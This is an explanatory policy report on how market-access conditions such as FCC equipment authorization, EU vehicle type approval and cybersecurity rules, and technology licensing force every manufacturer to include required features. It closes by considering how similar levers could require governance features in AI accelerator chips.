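# How Market-Access Conditions Made Hardware Mandates Bind Every Manufacturer, and What Could Bind All AI Chip Vendors

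## What a market-access condition is and how it can bind every maker

A hardware mandate is a binding requirement that every product of a defined kind contain a given physical or firmware feature, such as a seat belt in a car or a security chip in a laptop. Firmware is the low-level software that a maker stores in the device. A market-access condition is a requirement that a supplier must meet before it may sell, import, register, connect or license its product. A mandate is often paired with a market-access condition, which determines what a supplier loses by leaving out the required feature. The lever is the particular permission, licence or input that somebody can withhold from a supplier that does not comply.

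Public agencies set some market-access conditions, while licensing bodies and software companies set others. To bind every maker, a condition must be attached to something that all makers need, including unwilling and foreign ones.

### Why an order to makers is not enough

The simplest mandate is an order to fit a feature, with a fine for makers that do not. It works less well when the feature costs money and benefits the buyer little. Many mandates cover such features, since makers rarely need an order to supply what customers already want. For instance, shielding that keeps a device from interfering with nearby radios helps the neighbours more than the owner.

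Suppose two makers each build a device for $90 and sell 500,000 a year at $100 (invented figures). A mandate then requires a feature that adds $4 to the cost of each device. The first maker adds it and earns $6 a unit. Its rival leaves it out, cuts the price to $97 and still earns $7. If the first maker matches that price, its profit falls to $3 a unit, and if it doesn't, it loses customers. A fine of $1 million a year would not deter the rival, which saves $2 million a year by breaking the rule, and the expected fine is even smaller if the authority may never find out. If the rival keeps its factory and its money abroad, the authority may be unable to fine it at all. The first maker then has a reason to stop complying too.

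European legislators have made the same complaint in general terms. In the recitals (the stated reasons) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which governs checks on products, they warned that non-compliant goods might distort competition with firms selling compliant ones. They gave this as a reason for stricter enforcement but did not estimate the sales that compliant firms lose.

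Now suppose the authority bars from sale every unit that lacks the feature. The rival must then choose between a profit of $3 million from selling compliant devices at $100 and no profit in that market, rather than weighing a saving of $2 million against a fine. The first maker can also raise its price a little without losing buyers to a cheaper device that lacks the feature.

An advance permission also shifts the burden of coming forward, because the supplier has to apply for it, whereas under a plain order the authority has to find the offender. A factory's being abroad matters less, because the authority can act against the goods or their importer. The European Union accordingly applies its product checks whether or not the goods come from inside the Union, and for certain products it requires a firm established there to which the authorities can address their requests. Similarly, a foreign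 vehicle maker must name a US resident to receive legal papers on its behalf, according to the *Importation and Certification FAQs* of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards.

A market-access condition binds a maker only if selling in that market is still worthwhile after the cost of complying. If the feature cost $12 and buyers refused to pay more, both makers in the example would do better to leave. A maker that never meant to sell there loses nothing by ignoring the condition. Someone also has to check for compliance at the border or in shops, because without inspection the condition has no more force than an ordinary order.

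### The five levers

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires radio-frequency devices to pass a procedure called equipment authorization. Under the FCC's *Approval Guide*, nobody may market such a device in the United States, or import it, before it has the proper authorization.

Under type approval, a public authority approves a product model in advance, and every unit must then match the approved type. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) covers cars, lorries, buses and their trailers. Under it, the maker issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle it produces, and approved vehicles can be registered for road traffic.

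Under self-certification with import checks, the maker declares that its product complies and the authority checks afterwards. In the United States, motor vehicle manufacturers certify their own products and do not need type approval (NHTSA, 2016). The maker attaches a permanent label to the vehicle, and the importer files a declaration with customs.

A technology licence works through intellectual property and secret keys. The owner of a technology that every product of a given kind needs licenses it only to makers that accept its terms. The not-for-profit DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), for example, licenses the scrambling system that protects films on DVD. According to DVD CCA's *Frequently Asked Questions and Answers*, licensed players may not let users switch the protection off.

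A platform requirement comes from the company whose operating system or network the product must work with. According to Microsoft's *TPM recommendations*, since 28 July 2016 every new device model for the desktop editions of Windows has had to include version 2.0 of the Trusted Platform Module (a component that stores cryptographic keys) and enable it by default. Microsoft can withhold certification from models that don't comply, and TechRadar's *Microsoft has a clever plan to secure Windows 10 devices* quoted the company as promising to enforce the rule through its hardware certification programme.

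These levers overlap in practice. The FCC's equipment authorization, for example, includes two procedures. In the stricter one, certification, an FCC-recognized laboratory tests the device, and a separate certification body reviews the file and issues the grant. In the lighter one, the supplier's declaration of conformity, the supplier arranges the tests, keeps the records and warrants that each unit complies, much as American carmakers certify their own vehicles. A lever can also enforce requirements that have little to do with its original purpose. The FCC uses equipment authorization chiefly to prevent harmful interference, but also to enforce limits on human exposure to radio energy and hearing-aid compatibility rules for wireless handsets.

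A market-access condition can also apply to components, not just finished products. The DVD CCA requires a licence of any company that receives, uses or distributes certain components, such as a DVD chip containing the scrambling system. An unlicensed assembler therefore cannot lawfully avoid the terms by buying the chip from a licensed supplier.

### The order of work

Binding every maker requires decisions in this order: which products to cover, what to withhold, what test to set, how to close exemptions, who pays, and how to check compliance. The order matters because early mistakes are hard to correct later. For example, even a strict test doesn't apply to a product that falls outside the definition of covered products.

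Definitions tend to rest on things an inspector can measure. The European Union's vehicle rules define a motor vehicle as a power-driven vehicle with at least four wheels and a maximum design speed above 25 km/h, but exclude several groups, such as farm vehicles and those built only for the armed services. Any such boundary gives a maker whose product is close to it a reason to design the product to fall just on the other side.

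The choice of condition depends on who needs permission and when. The vehicle regulation distinguishes between "making available on the market", which means supplying a product for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, free of charge or not, and "entry into service", which means the product's first use for its intended purpose. A company that builds a machine for its own use may never make it available on the market, but it cannot use the machine as intended without entering it into service. A condition that applies only to sale can therefore miss that company.

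The next part is the test, which must define what counts as having the feature. Requiring only that the feature be present may be too weak. Microsoft requires makers to enable the security module as well as install it, and the DVD licence terms address what the user can undo after purchase. Someone must also decide who does the testing and whether the result covers one sample or every unit that follows.

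Exemptions usually have a sensible reason, but suppliers look for ways to use them. NHTSA admits vehicles at least 25 years old whether or not they meet the safety standards. It also treats a vehicle that arrives without its engine and drive train as a collection of parts. To stop importers from using this rule to avoid the standards, it requires them to remove any non-compliant item that has its own standard, such as tyres or seat belts, before entry. Microsoft leaves the security module optional for IoT Core, its edition of Windows for small connected devices. New ways of selling can also create unplanned gaps. European legislators found that firms storing and dispatching goods for online sellers were doing much of an importer's job without fitting the usual legal definition of an importer, so they added those firms to the list of businesses that the authorities can act against.

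Checking compliance is the last step, and it continues for as long as the mandate does. Enforcement authorities differ in funding, powers and zeal. The European Union has acknowledged that these differences make enforcement more rigorous in some member states than in others, which can bring back the uneven competition the condition was meant to remove.

### Three ways of paying

Somebody has to pay the $4 in the example above. Under public reimbursement, the state pays makers or operators for some or all of the cost of fitting the feature. This removes much of the reason to cheat, but taxpayers bear the expense and the state must decide which costs are genuine. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on access to AI models, proposes a limited version for AI chips: development banks or dedicated funds would subsidize the first chips with governance features in public services such as health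 systems.

Makers can recover the cost of a required feature through higher prices. Economists call the share of the cost that buyers pay the pass-through. If the feature costs $4 and the price rises by $3, pass-through is 75 per cent and the maker absorbs the remaining dollar. Pass-through depends on how readily buyers would do without the product and on whether rivals bear the same cost, so a condition that binds every maker tends to raise it.

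The remaining route is a licence fee, which the body that owns the technology charges each company that uses it. The income can help pay for testing and enforcement. For DVDs, both disc makers and player makers take licences. The fee is still a cost to these companies, and they may pass some of it on to buyers through higher prices.

### AI accelerators and the companies that supply them

An AI accelerator is a processor that does very large numbers of calculations in parallel, as training and running an AI model requires. Most of those calculations are multiplications of large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first developed for drawing images, are good at this, and *Architectural Design and Performance Analysis of FPGA based AI Accelerators* (2026) ranks them as the usual first choice, partly because they have mature software. Other accelerators are custom-designed only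 for AI. The longest-running of these is Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the TPU's core is a unit for multiplying such tables. Large models need thousands of accelerators working together, so the chips that concern governments are mostly in data centres.

Some governments want security features in every one of these chips, partly to enforce export controls. The United States and allied countries restrict sales of advanced accelerators to keep adversaries from using them for military purposes and surveillance, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe several features that could help. Location verification, meaning any way of confirming where a chip is, would let an owner show that its chips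 had not gone to a forbidden buyer. Other mechanisms would report how much computation a training run used, or limit how many chips an operator can connect. Under offline licensing, a chip would stop working without a valid cryptographic permit. Location verification has made the most political progress. The Chip Security Act, a US bill on the subject, was being considered for inclusion in the Senate's annual defence bill in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

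Hardware attracts this attention because a chip is in one place at a time and comes from one of a few factories, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. The target is also narrow. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023. However, some buyers have linked large numbers of gaming GPUs to train AI models, in breach of Nvidia's terms, which makes it harder to decide which chips to cover.

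Researchers disagree about the main obstacle to building governance features into AI chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* identifies it as getting chip companies to take part before any rule obliges them to, and treats technical feasibility as secondary. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorted 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and graded each from deployable now to speculative. Ansari rated the mechanisms a treaty would most need, such as metering computation on the chip, among the least mature. Much of the disagreement probably arises because the researchers have different features in mind. A market-access condition can give companies a reason to adopt a feature that engineers know how to build, but it cannot by itself make an immature feature work.

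The suppliers can be classed by what they need from other parties. Merchant vendors, such as Nvidia and AMD, sell AI chips to others, so they depend on being allowed to sell and export them.

An in-house chip is one that a company designs mainly for its own data centres. The leading examples are Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing power, estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, chiefly because of its TPUs. The distinction between in-house and merchant chips is also shifting. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) credits TPUs to Google but notes that Broadcom planned to begin selling them to outside customers such as the AI developer Anthropic.

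The remaining class is Chinese makers that serve their home market. Huawei, which makes Ascend chips, is the largest that Epoch AI tracks, and *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) also lists Cambricon and Moore Threads. Epoch AI assigns all Ascend chips to Chinese customers because it has found no evidence of significant sales abroad. As long as Huawei sells few of these chips abroad, it would lose little if the United States or Europe barred its AI chips.

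## Refusing authorization to sell or import: the FCC's equipment rules

The FCC's authority to authorize equipment comes from a statute less than a page long, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 90-379* (1968), which added section 302 to the Communications Act of 1934, the main US law on radio and telecommunications. Section 302 lets the FCC limit the interference that devices may cause, and it forbids anyone to manufacture, import, sell, offer for sale, ship or use a device that breaks the limits.

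Until then the FCC had to act mainly against whoever was operating the device. One example in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Regulation of Devices Capable of Causing Radio Interference* (1968), the record of a hearing on the bill, is the diathermy machine, which warms body tissue with high-frequency currents. A doctor who owned one had not designed it, might not know that it disturbed the neighbours' reception, and could do little except switch it off. The FCC had to trace and deal with owners one at a time, while the maker went on selling the same model. If a maker sold 20,000 badly shielded units, the FCC had to police 20,000 owners instead of one factory.

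The FCC later gave a related reason for stopping devices early, noting in its *Revision of Part 2 of the Commission's Rules* (1997) that if a product turned out after delivery not to comply, the manufacturer could find it very difficult to get the product back from the purchaser.

Section 302 exempted devices made solely for export, those for the US government's use, and those that an electric utility builds or installs for itself. The ban covers use as well as sale, so it also applies to other companies that build machines only for their own premises.

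### One router's way to market

The maker of a new home Wi-Fi router built in a foreign factory, for example, first works out which procedure applies. The Wi-Fi transmitter needs certification, but the router's ordinary digital circuits could qualify for the less demanding supplier's declaration. The FCC warns that one device can fall under both procedures. An FCC-recognized laboratory then tests the router against the technical limits.

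A first-time applicant gets a registration number and a grantee code from the FCC and can reuse both for later products. It sends the test results and a technical file to a certification body. If the body approves the router, it uploads the file to the FCC's database and issues the grant there. The maker then prints the FCC ID on the label so that anyone can look up the grant.

At the border, the importer or its customs broker must determine that the router meets one of the FCC's conditions for entry. Officials may refuse entry to goods that meet none of these conditions, or order them back to the port. For a year after entry, the FCC can demand the importer's evidence or ask to test the router.

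Certification bodies have to test samples of the products they have approved, so checks continue after the router goes on sale. The manufacturer can make small design changes without a filing, but larger ones require either a filing or a new authorization. If another company alters the router, a rule the FCC adopted in 1997 makes that company responsible for the router's compliance.

A supplier can usually take the other route, the supplier's declaration, for a computer monitor with no radio. It may have the monitor tested by a laboratory the FCC has not recognized, provided the laboratory keeps records of its facilities and measurements. This route is quicker and cheaper, and probably sensible for products that can do little harm, but it leaves the FCC without a register of what suppliers have declared. In *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain*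 (2026), a July order with further proposals attached, the FCC asked whether to make suppliers register these products too.

### What can enter before authorization

Some devices can be imported without a grant. Section 2.1204 of title 47 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the conditions for entry. A device can enter if it has a valid authorization, or if it needs none and meets the technical rules. It can also enter for repair, for re-export or for the US government's exclusive use. Four other exemptions depend on the quantity imported.

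| Purpose of import | Maximum units | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and product development | 4,000 | No sale or marketing |
| Trade-show demonstration | 400 | No sale or marketing |
| Stocking shops before certification | 12,000 | No display, use or delivery to end users |
| Personal use | 3 | Not for sale, and only certain kinds of device |

The FCC can approve larger numbers for testing, trade shows and stocking. The testing and trade-show limits apply to each distinct model, and the stocking limit applies to each FCC ID. Four thousand test units is a small number for a mobile phone, but it could equal a whole year's sales of an expensive industrial machine. For such products, the restriction on sale and marketing matters far more than the limit on quantity.

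The import rules generally don't cover parts and subassemblies unless they amount to an almost finished device. This exclusion doesn't apply to computer circuit boards that count as peripherals, so an importer can't avoid the rules by shipping the board without the computer.

Manufacturers have long pressed for more freedom to market devices before authorization. The FCC's *Marketing and Equipment Authorizations* (1997) allowed them to advertise and display all radio-frequency devices at that stage, demonstrate them at trade shows, and offer them to business, industrial, scientific and medical users. Manufacturers still could not deliver a device until it was authorized. A broadcasters' association objected that businesses which had already bought equipment would press manufacturers to deliver it early. The FCC replied that it had seen no sign of abuse under similar rules for certain digital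 devices.

The FCC refused to extend the change to consumers. It thought it unrealistic to expect manufacturers to take orders from potentially millions of people and then hold back delivery. It also rejected a request from IBM and Northern Telecom to sell prototypes for customer trials.

After a petition from the Consumer Technology Association, the FCC reversed its position on consumer orders. Its *Allowing Earlier Equipment Marketing and Importation Opportunities* (2021) let makers sell to consumers before authorization if they explained that delivery depended on it. It also created the exemption for stocking shops. The agency had proposed a limit of 4,000 units but raised it to 12,000 after companies argued that 4,000 would not cover the country's shops.

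The new exemption let unauthorized devices get much closer to buyers, but it came with safeguards. The importer must already have finished testing and applied for certification, and each unit or its packaging must carry a temporary warning label. The maker or importer also keeps ownership of the devices, so one identifiable company is responsible for getting them back if the application fails. That company must be able to retrieve them and must keep records for five years of who received them.

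### Features that Congress required

Congress has used the same kind of market-access condition to require features unrelated to interference. In the early 1960s, many American television sets received only the VHF channels, numbered 2 to 13. Stations on the higher UHF channels had few viewers as a result, which gave buyers little reason to pay for a UHF tuner. The All-Channel Receiver Act of 1962 let the FCC require sets to receive both, and banned importing non-compliant sets or shipping them between states for sale to the public. The FCC used this power again in 2002 to require digital tuners in new sets. Owners of old sets later got federal coupons towards converter boxes.

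The Telecommunications Act of 1996 similarly banned the shipping of televisions with screens of 13 inches or more unless they had a V-chip, a feature that lets parents block programmes by rating.

Congress used equipment authorization to keep radio scanners from receiving cellular calls. Early mobile phones sent calls unencrypted, so anybody with a scanner that could tune to the right frequencies could listen. In 1992, Public Law 102-556, which Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014) lists among the amendments to section 302, directed the FCC to deny authorization to scanners that could receive cellular calls or that users could readily alter to do so. A ban on making or importing these scanners followed.

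Here Congress required makers to leave a capability out, and a scanner could fail if its owner could "readily" alter it to add that capability. This test is harder to apply than a check for a tuner because "readily" requires judging the owner's skill and effort.

### Refusal because of who made the device

All these rules set requirements for the product itself. Since 2021 the United States has also used equipment authorization to exclude products because of who made them, and the maker cannot get those products authorized by redesigning them or passing a laboratory test.

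Congress moved towards this in stages. A 2018 defence law stopped federal agencies from buying certain equipment from several Chinese companies. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2020 then told the FCC to publish a "Covered List" of communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security, and barred the use of FCC subsidies to buy them. Private customers could still buy them with their own money.

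In June 2021 the FCC proposed to refuse authorization to any equipment on the list. Some commenters doubted that any statute gave it that power, but Congress settled the matter that November with the Secure Equipment Act, which ordered the agency to adopt the rule. The ban it adopted in November 2022 covered all telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from Huawei and ZTE. For Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, it covered only equipment for certain uses, such as public safety and the surveillance of critical infrastructure.

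Hikvision and Dahua, which make security cameras, challenged the rule in court. In *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (Pan, 2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that Congress had ratified the list as it stood when it passed the Secure Equipment Act, so the companies could no longer argue that their products did not belong on it. But the court struck down the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure, which covered any system or asset "connected to" 16 economic sectors or 55 national functions. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court observed that such a definition could include coffee shops and dry-cleaners.

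This partial victory did not get new cameras onto the market. The FCC would not authorize them for permitted uses until their manufacturer had an approved plan to keep its products out of prohibited uses, and it would not approve a plan without a new definition. Communications Daily's *Hikvision Asks DC Circuit to Order FCC Action on Device Certification Requests* (2025) quoted Hikvision telling the court that the FCC had finally conceded a "freeze on Hikvision's applications". By late June 2026 the FCC had still approved no plan. A company can often keep selling while it disputes what an ordinary prohibition means, but if it needs permission in advance, it loses sales every month that permission is delayed.

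The 2022 rule left existing authorizations in place, so older models could still be imported and sold. The FCC closed most of this gap on 26 June 2026. *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026), a notice named after the two FCC offices that issued it, banned further import and marketing of previously authorized equipment listed by 2024. For the three companies with use-based restrictions, the ban covers only the prohibited uses. Customers may keep what they have bought. One installer reported holding $28,000 of Hikvision stock and depending on the brand for all its revenue. The FCC accepted that some firms would lose money but gave more weight to national security.

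The notice suspended the ban for critical infrastructure until a new definition took effect. The FCC adopted one in July, and Mondaq's *FCC Expands Supply Chain Bans, Implicating Online Marketplaces* says it follows existing definitions in statute and at the Department of Homeland Security. Hikvision had filed another petition in December 2025 against the procedure for limiting old authorizations, and that case was still pending when the June notice appeared.

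### Components, countries and laboratories

A ban on named manufacturers is easy to evade if another company can put the same chips in its own devices. In October 2025 the FCC began to close this gap. From 26 December, it refused authorization to any device containing a modular transmitter (a ready-made radio unit) that was itself on the Covered List (FCC 2025).

The July 2026 order extended the refusal to devices containing "logic-bearing hardware components" from listed companies. The FCC said this term covers everything except "dumb" components such as screws and nails. The FCC refuses to authorize a device containing such a component if it would have refused the same device made entirely by the listed company. It therefore refuses a telecommunications device with a Huawei processor even if the device's maker has no other connection with Huawei. The FCC reasoned that a compromised chip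 operates beneath the software defences and can undermine the security of the whole device. Trade associations objected that "logic-bearing hardware components" was too vague for manufacturers to know which parts to avoid.

The rule took effect on 13 October 2026, and nine days later the FCC announced that it had blocked a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter. Both contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. According to The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026), no complete list of barred component makers exists, and Huawei did not list HiSilicon in its 2023 filing of subsidiaries. Manufacturers therefore have to investigate their suppliers themselves. The early refusals show that the FCC can catch a well-known chip company, but they are little evidence of how it would detect an obscure affiliate.

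The Covered List now also includes whole classes of foreign-made products, regardless of manufacturer. The FCC added foreign-made drones and their critical components in December 2025. It added foreign-made consumer routers in March 2026 (FCC, 2026), even though nearly all consumer routers come from abroad, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers* (2026). It added foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots on 28 July. These entries prevent new models from being authorized, but shops may generally keep selling models that already are.

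A foreign maker can still apply for conditional approval from the Department of War or, in some cases, the Department of Homeland Security. Netgear, Adtran, Amazon and eero obtained approvals for certain routers in April 2026. The government has also extended a general exemption for some drones and drone components to January 2028. *FCC Clears More Drones, Inverters, Robots From Covered List* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported further exemptions in early November. The Legal 500 notes that applicants must commit to a plan for moving manufacture to the United States, so approval may depend on a commitment that laboratory tests cannot verify.

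These listings would have blocked software updates that fix security flaws in existing routers and drones, because the October 2025 rules barred makers from modifying a previously authorized device if the modified version would count as covered. The FCC therefore waived the restriction for software and firmware updates, and the waivers now run until 2029. It has also allowed some hardware changes where router makers could not obtain the original parts.

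The FCC also restricts the laboratories that test the products. It had already refused to recognize laboratories that foreign adversaries own or control. On 29 October 2026 it decided to recognize only laboratories in the United States or in economies with a reciprocal recognition agreement. The change takes effect on 1 December 2028, and earlier authorizations will remain valid. The Legal 500's *FCC Further Restricts Foreign Participation In Equipment Authorization Program* (2026) cites the FCC's finding that 82.3 per cent of testing in the previous year took place in China, which has no such agreement.

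Most of the testing will therefore have to move in about two years. Capacity could shrink sooner, since recognition lasts for up to two years and some Chinese laboratories may choose not to renew it. If too few replacement laboratories open in time, even compliant products will have to wait for testing.

Refusing authorization also does little to stop sellers who never apply for it. A campaign the FCC launched with online marketplaces in 2025 led them to remove more than 4 million devices. Unauthorized products had therefore been reaching the market in large numbers, though the figure doesn't measure their share of sales. The July 2026 order clarifies that the marketing rules can apply to the marketplaces themselves and requires them to show a certified device's FCC ID where customers buy it.

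### Where power over interference ends

Almost every product with digital circuitry emits some radio energy, so the FCC's authorization procedure covers far more than radios. Mondaq's *Tip Of The Spear* argues that this breadth and the procedure's speed have made it a favourite tool of national security officials. Once they determine that a product poses a risk, the FCC usually adds it to the list by the next business day.

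*American Library Association v. FCC*, decided in 2005 by the same appeals court that later heard Hikvision's case, gives part of the answer. The FCC had ordered manufacturers to make digital television receivers respond to the "broadcast flag", a code in the signal that restricted redistribution of the programme. Libraries and consumer groups sued, and the court struck down the order because the Communications Act gave the FCC control over transmission, reception and interference, but no general power over what a receiver does with a programme after receiving it.

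When Congress wanted to regulate receivers for other purposes, it usually passed a specific law. Examples include the All-Channel Receiver Act, the V-chip provision, and a 1982 amendment to section 302 that let the FCC set standards for how well home electronics resist outside interference.

The FCC now reads its general powers more broadly. In its July 2026 order, it relied partly on the Secure Equipment Act but also claimed independent authority to ban components. Section 302 allows rules "consistent with the public interest, convenience, and necessity", and the agency argued that the public interest includes national security. It cited several court decisions, including *Huawei v. FCC* and *China Telecom v. FCC*. But those two cases concerned subsidies for network equipment and a carrier's permission to operate, so they are weaker support for dictating how a manufacturer designs a device.

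The component ban has a stronger legal basis than the broadcast flag did, because Congress had already told the FCC to exclude the listed companies' equipment. Congress has not told the FCC to require a security feature in everyone's products, including AI servers. Unless the feature concerned radio emissions, the FCC would probably need a new statute to defend such a requirement in court.

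## Approving each model before registration: European type approval and CE marking

The European Union (EU) already makes electronic security a condition of access to its car market. Since 7 July 2024, nobody has been able to register an ordinary new car there without an approval showing how its maker protects it from hackers. From December 2027, a broader law will require security in most connected products, and its text covers AI chips.

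Under one law, a public authority must approve a car model in advance. Under the other, makers of most other connected products will assess their products themselves and apply the CE mark, a label declaring that a product meets EU law.

### From the application to the number plate

Suppose a Korean carmaker wants to sell a new hatchback in Europe. Under the European Union's vehicle regulation, it must first appoint a representative established in the EU. It then applies to an approval authority in one member state of its choice and submits drawings and data describing the car. The authority can also demand access to the car's software and algorithms.

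Next, a technical service (a testing organization designated by the authority) tests cars that represent the model. Where a test allows a range of conditions, the service may pick any value in that range, which makes it harder for the maker to tune the car to one known setting. The maker can also get separate approvals for individual systems and components and submit them with its application.

The authority checks that the maker has procedures to keep building the car as tested. If everything is in order, it issues a type-approval certificate that is valid in every member state. It must then keep testing samples from the factory, at least once every three years unless the rules for a particular system set another interval. If new cars no longer match the approved type, the authority can withdraw the approval.

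Each car also needs its own certificate of conformity. Since 5 July 2026, makers have been able to issue it as electronic data that registration authorities can read. Without a valid certificate, nobody may sell the car, register it or put it into service. A registration clerk therefore only has to check that the car has a valid certificate, and doesn't need to know anything about brakes or encryption.

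Refusing registration works equally well against domestic and foreign makers because their customers all need number plates. The importer must also check that the model is approved and that each car has its certificate, but the system doesn't depend entirely on the importer's honesty. If a car slips past customs, its owner still has to register it before driving it on public roads. An unauthorized security camera, by contrast, works as soon as somebody plugs it in, which is one reason the FCC has had to ask online marketplaces to remove such devices. Refusing registration has less effect on vehicles that never use public roads, and the regulation mostly doesn't cover them.

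An existing approval also lapses when a new requirement becomes mandatory for all new vehicles, unless the authority can extend the approval to cover it. Legislators can therefore require a feature in new models first and later in older models still in production. The EU also used type approval to require eCall, which phones the emergency services after a serious crash, in new types of car and light van from 31 March 2018.

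### How one approval counts in many countries

A 1958 United Nations agreement extends this system beyond Europe. Countries that join it choose which UN vehicle regulations to apply, and those applying the same regulation accept each other's approvals under it. The EU accepts UN approvals in place of its own for the subjects listed in its vehicle regulation. A carmaker can therefore have a vehicle system approved in, for example, Japan and use that approval towards whole-vehicle approval in Europe. The United States has not joined the agreement and lets carmakers certify their own vehicles.

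Mutual recognition saves makers from repeating tests, but each country must then rely on the others to be careful. This matters most when a regulation calls for judgement. Two laboratories testing the same car should measure similar braking distances, but they could easily disagree about whether its defences against hackers are "proportionate".

*UN Regulation No. 155* (UNECE, 2025), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's current vehicle cybersecurity rules, contains procedures meant to limit such differences. An authority must show the others its methods and criteria at least 14 days before it first uses them to grant an approval. The others can comment, and if a disagreement persists, a UN working party agrees on a common interpretation that all the authorities must follow. Each authority must also share every approval it grants, with the supporting documents, within 14 days.

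### Regulation 155: what makers must prove

Regulation 155 requires an assessment of both the company and the car. The company must have a cyber security management system, meaning a set of processes for finding risks, testing defences and responding to attacks. These processes must cover suppliers as well as the maker's own work, and must continue after production ends until no vehicle of the type is still in operation.

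An authority assesses the management system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The maker must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its defences still work. If the certificate expires or the authority withdraws it, the authority must reconsider the model approvals that depend on it, so a failure in the maker's processes can put several approvals at risk.

For each model, the maker must assess the risks from a long list of threats, such as fake software updates, infected USB sticks and attacks through the maker's own servers. It must then protect the car against the risks it finds and test the protection. The car must also be able to detect attacks and record data that investigators can use.

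The authority reads the documents and tests a sample vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. It must refuse approval if the maker ignored a listed threat, left an identified risk without protection or tested too little. It must also refuse if the maker supplied too little information to judge the vehicle, so a maker gains nothing by withholding documents. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, says the requirements map closely onto ISO 21434, an industry standard for vehicle cybersecurity.

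The regulation mostly lets the maker choose the components, unlike an order to fit a seat belt. Makers can therefore change their defences as attacks change, but the result depends heavily on the skill of the people who review those defences.

### The models that makers withdrew

The EU applied the rule to new vehicle types from July 2022 and to all new vehicles from 7 July 2024, according to Carscoops. The second date mattered more for older models, whose makers had designed the electronics before the rule existed. Regulation 155 made some allowance for models first approved before July 2024. A maker that could show it had been unable to develop such a model under a certified management system could instead demonstrate that it had considered security adequately during development. It could also replace a listed defence with another if the listed one was technically infeasible.

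Several makers still chose to stop selling old models in the EU. The German broadcaster DW listed Volkswagen's Up and Transporter T6.1 and the combustion-engine versions of Porsche's Macan, Boxster and Cayman. CAR Magazine's *Cybersecurity and car thefts* added the Renault Zoe and Volkswagen's electric e-Up.

Thomas Schäfer, head of the Volkswagen brand, blamed the cost. Cyber Daily quoted him as saying that Volkswagen would otherwise need "a completely new electronics architecture", which "would simply be too expensive". A Porsche spokesman likewise said that the company would not convert the Macan's platform, according to Carsifu's *Porsche to stop sales of Macan in EU due to cybersecurity rules* (2023). Because the deadline applied to registration, Porsche planned to end sales some months earlier, in the spring of 2024, so that it could deliver the last cars in time for their owners to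 register them.

The press may have blamed the regulation for too many withdrawals. S&P Global Mobility, which forecasts car production, examined nine models reportedly withdrawn because of the regulation and confirmed that it had affected five: the Porsche Boxster, 718 Cayman and Macan, and the Audi R8 and TT. It estimated that upgrading an existing model could easily cost more than $1 million, even for a small car with few features. A manufacturer can recover that sum more easily on a car that will sell in large numbers for years than on one that sells slowly or will soon be replaced. Porsche was already preparing electric successors to the Macan and 718, although it had meant to sell the petrol versions beside them for a while.

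The rule therefore bound these makers, but they did not add security to the old cars. The models went off sale in the EU, while Porsche kept selling the petrol versions in countries without the rule. In *Cybersecurity regulations*, Autocar expected most of the affected models to disappear from right-hand-drive markets too, since makers build fewer cars for those markets.

Hogg (2024), writing in Fortune, suggested that the withdrawals could help Chinese brands gain market share in Europe. That is plausible where those brands sell newer designs, because complying with a security rule costs least when a maker can include the defences from the start.

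### Exemptions for small numbers and old stock

BusinessLIVE's *Cybersecurity laws kill some petrol Porsche models in EU* (2024) reported that the high-performance Cayman GT4 RS and Boxster Spyder RS stayed on sale, exempt from the rule because Porsche made so few of them. EU law lets a type built in small series gain approval by meeting a shorter list of technical requirements. *Small series and end-of-series limits* (2020), an annex to the vehicle regulation, caps the exemption at 1,500 passenger cars of one type a year across the EU.

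A member state can also grant a national approval for up to 250 cars of a type a year, under requirements it sets itself. That approval is valid only in that country, but other member states must accept it when asked unless they have reason to think its requirements aren't equivalent to their own. These limits count registrations and entries into service as well as sales, so a maker cannot avoid them by giving cars away or driving them on the road itself.

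If a car had a valid approval when it was built but is still unsold when that approval lapses, a member state may allow its registration for another 12 months, or 18 months for vehicles that different manufacturers complete in stages. The maker has to apply in each country and explain the technical or economic reasons why the vehicles can't meet the new requirements. Each country chooses between two limits on these registrations, one of which is 10 per cent of the cars of the types concerned that entered service there in the previous year. A maker that builds up a huge stock just before a deadline therefore risks being unable to register most of it.

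### Choosing a lenient authority

Makers choose their approval authority and pay it fees. Because one approval gives access to the whole EU market, makers have an incentive to seek the least demanding authority, a practice sometimes called approval shopping. Authorities that want the work have an incentive to be lenient. The dangers of weak supervision became obvious in 2015, when Volkswagen admitted fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

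The 2018 vehicle regulation made it harder to take a rejected model to an authority in another member state. If one authority refuses or withdraws an approval, the maker may not apply for the same type in another member state. The same applies if the maker withdraws its own application, so it can't avoid an expected refusal by pulling out and applying elsewhere. Each application must include a declaration that no approval for the type has been refused or withdrawn and that the maker has not withdrawn an application for it. An authority must also reject an application that presents the old type as new after trivial changes.

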